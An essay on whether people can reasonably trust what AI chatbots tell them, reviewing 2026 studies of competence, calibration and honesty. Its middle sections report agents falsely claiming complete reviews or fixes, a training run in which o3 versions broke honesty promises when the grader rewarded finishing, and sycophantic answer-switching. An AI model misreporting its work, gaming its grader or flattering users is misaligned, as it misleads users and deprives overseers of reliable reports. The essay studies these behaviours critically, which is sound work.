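People rely on thermometers even though thermometers don't assert anything. Most of those who deny that chatbots testify accept that people can learn from them. Mallory thinks that someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" gains knowledge. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* allows that people can use those outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but according to Freiman, she doesn't think passengers lose their grounds for believing an announcement when they discover that the voice is artificial.

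Whether a chatbot's output counts as telling someone something matters more to an anti-reductionist than to a reductionist, who wants evidence whatever the source is. If a chatbot tells nobody anything, the anti-reductionist's right to believe what one is told does not cover its output. The traveller would then need the kind of grounds she has for trusting a thermometer. Freiman describes Ernest Sosa's view that a person gains support for relying on an instrument by using it repeatedly and finding it right. Such grounds are not hard to get, since anyone who uses a chatbot every day has had many chances to do this.

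*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people treat a chatbot as an informant about facts but dismiss whatever it outputs about its own inner states. Šekrst's findings supply a reason for this difference that doesn't depend on whether we call the outputs assertions. If training makes a model deny being conscious whether or not it is, the denial is no evidence either way. Similarly, a man who tells his sick mother that her grandson is well, and would have said so in any case, is certainly making an assertion, but his words are no evidence of the grandson's health.

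A thermometer is easier to rely on than a chatbot because it measures one quantity, and anyone can check it against another thermometer. A chatbot will give directions, interpret a rash and recommend a novel in the same confident tone. A traveller who has found it right about train times for a year has good evidence that it is reliable about train times, but she still needs to know whether its directions are based on a map of the town she is in.

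## Whether the conditions for trust hold for AI systems' statements

A traveller can judge a chatbot's directions by the same six conditions that make a stranger's word likely to be true: a shared language, competence, a norm of honesty with consequences for breaking it, no strong motive to mislead, someone to hold accountable, and her ability to notice when one of these fails. Much of the evidence on how AI systems meet these conditions dates from the second half of 2026.

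### Shared language

Chatbots learned English from people's writing and seldom misuse a common word. But what a model treats as true may be less stable for word meanings than for places. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) took statements that a model treated as true and preceded each with another statement that the model did not reject. They then used the model's internal activity to check whether it still treated the original statement as true. The typical model did so in 88 per cent of these pairings for statements about where cities are, and in 74 per cent for definitions of words. Definitions are vaguer than locations, and the twelve models were smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

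Users have more reason to be wary of what a chatbot says about its own work, such as "done", "checked" and "98 per cent sure". A colleague who said these things would usually have done the work or have a fair idea of his accuracy.

### Competence

Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither when a model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the table, answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must answer about 12 per cent wrongly. It gives a partial answer or none to the other 9 per cent or so.

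So when Fable lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does so 4 per cent of the time. Suppose Carbon had the right answer to just 60 of every 100 questions (an invented figure). It would give wrong answers to fewer than two of the other 40, so about 97 per cent of the answers it gave would be true, compared with 87 per cent of Fable's. A traveller who can look elsewhere when a chatbot declines to answer may be better off with one that has fewer right answers but also gives fewer wrong ones.

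Those questions are hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models are dependable on easy ones, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants, and put every question to 18 models six times. They kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original, and chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

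The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get sixteen answers in a row right, four for each of the four questions in a group. The five models averaged 85.8 per cent, from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

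The relevant figure for a traveller who asks one question is 97 per cent. The stricter test matters to someone who checks a few answers and then trusts the chatbot with similar questions. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. A user who had checked those three answers would have learned little about the fourth.

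People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, so the best models beat them on a single try. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Fricker lets a hearer presume that a speaker is competent about familiar objects in front of him, but that is one of the least safe things to presume about a chatbot describing a photograph.

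Models also do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' flagship models on 41 questions about a fictional collection of financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, the models got between 83 and 89 per cent right. When they had to search the whole collection, they got between 68 and 81 per cent right, and between 38 and 71 per cent on questions that needed five linked look-ups. Sánchez, who works for a company in this field, warns that several of the paper's conclusions depend on the method of grading.

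A user could cope with such errors if models stated lower confidence when they were likely to be wrong. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez also ran, OpenAI's and Google's models both reported an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but OpenAI's was right 97 per cent of the time and Google's was right 84 per cent of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined individual answers on one narrow task and found that, for five of six models, higher confidence did not indicate that an answer was right. Stated confidence mainly indicated which model had produced the answer.

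### Published rules and measured behaviour

Developers publish honesty rules for their models. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models must not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out even white lies. Both companies also look for breaches. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic's reports on new models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours.

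Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked twelve models, acting as agents that could open files and run commands, to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and to describe how they had done the review. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once, and nothing in the instructions encouraged dishonesty. The researchers then compared each report with a log of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

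Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. They admitted this in about a fifth of these incomplete reviews, did not mention it in 27.5 per cent, and falsely reported a complete review in 52.8 per cent. Agents that made these false reports overlooked planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

These results are hard to reconcile with the published rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra did not mention the gap in 56 per cent of its incomplete reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never did that, but it falsely reported a complete review in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews. The test does not assess intent, so it cannot show that any model withheld information deliberately. But the reports of complete reviews are false even on a generous reading of "reviewed", because reviewing a file requires seeing at least some of it.

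The problem also appears in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave to software developers during real work, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In one case from the same collection of conversations, an agent said it had fixed a database's set-up. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it should have carried out. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done.

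A false statement may be a mistake, so some tests try to isolate lies. MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios, compares a model's answer under pressure with what it presents as true without that pressure, and counts a lie when the two conflict. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3 per cent on this test, while Code World Model and the others in the comparison scored around 45. None of these is among today's leading models.

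The MASK benchmark probably overstates how often models deceive their users, because some of its scenarios ask for disinformation. A user who requests a false press release isn't deceived by it, though its readers may be. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats whether a model should write disinformation on request as a question of harm, not of honesty toward the user.

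### What training rewards

A passer-by who lies risks feeling guilty, being punished or losing his good name. The closest equivalent for a model is a lower score in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, people or an automated grader score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A model's "motive" may be only a tendency that this process has strengthened.

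The process can strengthen dishonesty if graders miss it. Suppose an agent has not finished a task. An honest report of this earns 0.3 points, while a false report of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches it. A grader who catches half of the false reports still gives them 0.5 points on average, so training favours them. Honesty scores better only if the grader catches more than 70 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

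In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether training had taught a model to follow its grader in this way. A model that follows the grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

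| | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78 during training. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have narrowed the gap. Still, the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A speaker who tells the truth only when it is rewarded may be reliable, but a listener would need to know what is rewarded.

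Graders can also reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to give answers that suit the user's views. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that traced it to training in which agreeable answers scored better than correct ones. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" made ten models change 46 per cent of their answers.

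A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times, with and without a one-line objection from the user. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection, and when it did, it reached the correct answer in at least 85 per cent of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

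The wording of the objection also mattered, but differently for each model. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed 38 per cent more of its answers when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when the user said nothing, but only 5 per cent more when the user challenged it mildly. Haiku 4.5 changed its answers more often in response to the mild challenge. The models changed their answers most on questions where their answers already varied from one try to the next, and users most need an independent opinion on those questions.

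### What the company gains

The company that trains a model has its own interests. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company whose AI shifts its answers toward what the user already believes. The size of the shift depends on how sure the user is, how accurate the AI is on the topic, and how accurate the company advertises it to be. If users take a surprising answer as a sign of error, a company that advertises more accuracy than it can deliver on a topic may gain from shifting answers this way.

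Users may learn to allow for a chatbot's slant towards their own views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and gifts to strangers. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet these discussions brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had expected them to move further apart.

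Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. Two other results support this. People converged less when a chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, presumably because it flattered them more than they expected. People who seldom used AI also converged less than regular users, so newcomers may be the ones who take a slanted answer at face value. Commercial pressure to flatter seems to have limits, since the researchers found no trend toward greater sycophancy among 102 models from 17 companies, and participants rated the more flattering version as less useful.

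Advertising creates a more familiar conflict of interest. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, labelled to separate them from the answers, and promised that advertisers would not influence what the chatbot recommends. Users can't tell from the labels whether an answer favours an advertiser. Unless outsiders can check, OpenAI could make the same promise whether or not it intended to keep it.

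### Who answers for an error, and who notices it

A chatbot is less anonymous than a post on a travel forum, because people know which company runs it. The company can also correct a mistake for all its users at once, which no passer-by can do. But someone else usually bears the losses from a mistake. Sánchez gives the example of a portfolio manager who buys a security for a pension fund based on a model's research. The model faces no consequences, but the manager signs for the decision and may face legal action over it.

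A speaker's track record is also harder to establish when the speaker keeps changing. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google had withdrawn one version of Gemini and was sending requests for it to a newer one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent on their sixteen-answer test, and Fable 5.2 scored 74 per cent. Even when the new version is better, a user who has spent a year learning the old one's mistakes may have to start again.

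AI systems' errors seldom come with a warning. In the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, 39 per cent of failures by Anthropic's models included some expression of doubt, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often correct answers included similar doubts, so an expression of doubt may not be a useful sign of error.

Users catch some false reports, often after acting on them. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

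With AI agents, a hearer can have a log of everything the agent did. Where a log exists, checking it is clearly a better method than judging a speaker by his manner. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to compare each claim in a report with the log. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 per cent on a measure that combines how many unfaithful reports it finds with how many faithful ones it wrongly flags. The same model scored about 80 per cent without their guidance.

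### Three statements from one assistant

Suppose the traveller's AI assistant tells her three things while she plans a trip:

- William of Normandy won the Battle of Hastings in 1066.
- This rucksack is the best one for you.
- I have read the booking conditions of all 30 hotels, and none of them charges for late arrival.

| Condition | The battle | The rucksack | The 30 hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
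| Shared language | Clear | "Best" depends on what she values | "Read" may mean less than she thinks |
| Competence | Very high, since countless sources agree | Uncertain, since products and prices change | The assistant can read them all but may skip some |
| A norm with a cost | Graders easily catch an error | Graders have no agreed answer to check | Graders catch an error only if they compare the report with the log |
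| No motive to mislead | Nothing to gain | It may favour her leaning or an advertiser | Training may have rewarded reports that sound complete |
| Accountability | The company, and any user can expose an error | The company, but a slant is hard to prove | The company, and the log is evidence |
| Noticing failure | Any encyclopedia | Independent reviews | The log, or the hotels' websites |

She can believe the first statement without checking it, but the second, that the rucksack is "best", tells her less. If the assistant adds that the rucksack weighs 900 grams and fits under an aircraft seat, she can check both facts, and the word "best" adds little to them. She will learn more from a comparison if she asks for it before revealing which rucksack she likes.

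The results of Smyth and colleagues allow a rough estimate for the third. Agents covered every file in 366 runs, and in another 409 they falsely reported a complete review. A report of a complete review was therefore true in at most 366 of 775 cases, or 47 per cent, assuming that agents made this report in all 366 complete runs. Without the report, a user would put the chance of a complete review at 32 per cent. The report is therefore some evidence, but far too little to justify belief. Newer models may do better, and 30 short web pages may be an easier job than those in the experiment, but she should check the log before she books a hotel for a midnight arrival.

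She would rank these statements differently if a person had made them. A travel agent might well be unsure about 1066, but people are usually reliable about what they did in the last ten minutes. An AI assistant may be much more reliable about the eleventh century than about what it did that morning.

### Proposals for making trust warranted

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, who work at Google, propose changes that would make it reasonable to rely on such systems. They ask three things of the systems themselves:

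1. Competence that others can test. Experts would set a standard for each field before companies deploy a system widely in it. The system would also have to keep its knowledge up to date and distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
2. Falsifiability. A system should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would prove it wrong.
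3. Behaviour that matches intellectual virtues, such as truthfulness, humility about the limits of its knowledge and readiness to revise an answer. Marchal and colleagues think this behaviour matters whether or not anything like a human virtue lies behind it.

They also want AI systems to be subject to institutions, as human experts are subject to peer review and professional penalties. Each agent would carry a secure credential that identifies its owner and version, so a user could at least see when the speaker had changed. Agents would record their exchanges in a standard form, so a third agent could investigate when two disagreed. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", collections that people have checked and protected from machine-made text. The public would help decide how much error is tolerable in fields such as medicine, and companies would publicly retract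 false outputs.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures have drawbacks. Records of who produced what could help governments or companies spy on people. Long explanations tire readers, and simply seeing an explanation can make people trust an answer too much. A model's account of its reasoning may also be a plausible story that it produced afterward, so an audit trail is most useful when it consists of records the model did not write.

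Such records would settle whether the assistant had read the conditions of all 30 hotels. They would help less with the rucksack, because an audit trail could list the products the assistant compared but would not reveal whether its training had led it to favour advertisers' products. To find that out, somebody would have to test the assistant with many similar requests and see whether it recommended those products more often than it should.

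### When the AI system is the hearer

AI systems may have good reason to doubt what people tell them. Developers routinely test models in fictional situations and control most of what a model can learn about the world, so a model could reasonably treat a sincere offer from its developer as another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company reserve a pair of special markers for statements that it guarantees are not deliberate lies. The company would filter the markers out of users' messages, log every use and publish a quarterly report on whether it had kept its word. As exceptions, false statements could appear between the markers in the text from which models first learn, and in some safety tests of models that had learned not to rely on the markers. Tests could continue outside the markers, but the company would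 not make deceptive offers of cooperation to a model that did not know about the policy. The policy is meant to supply a norm, a consequence for breaking it and a way to notice breaches where a model has little other basis for trust. It faces the same difficulty as any stranger's assurance, because the model learns of it from the company whose honesty is in question. Forethought's partial answer is to start early, so that outsiders' discussion of the policy creates a long public record, which would be harder to fake than a promise.
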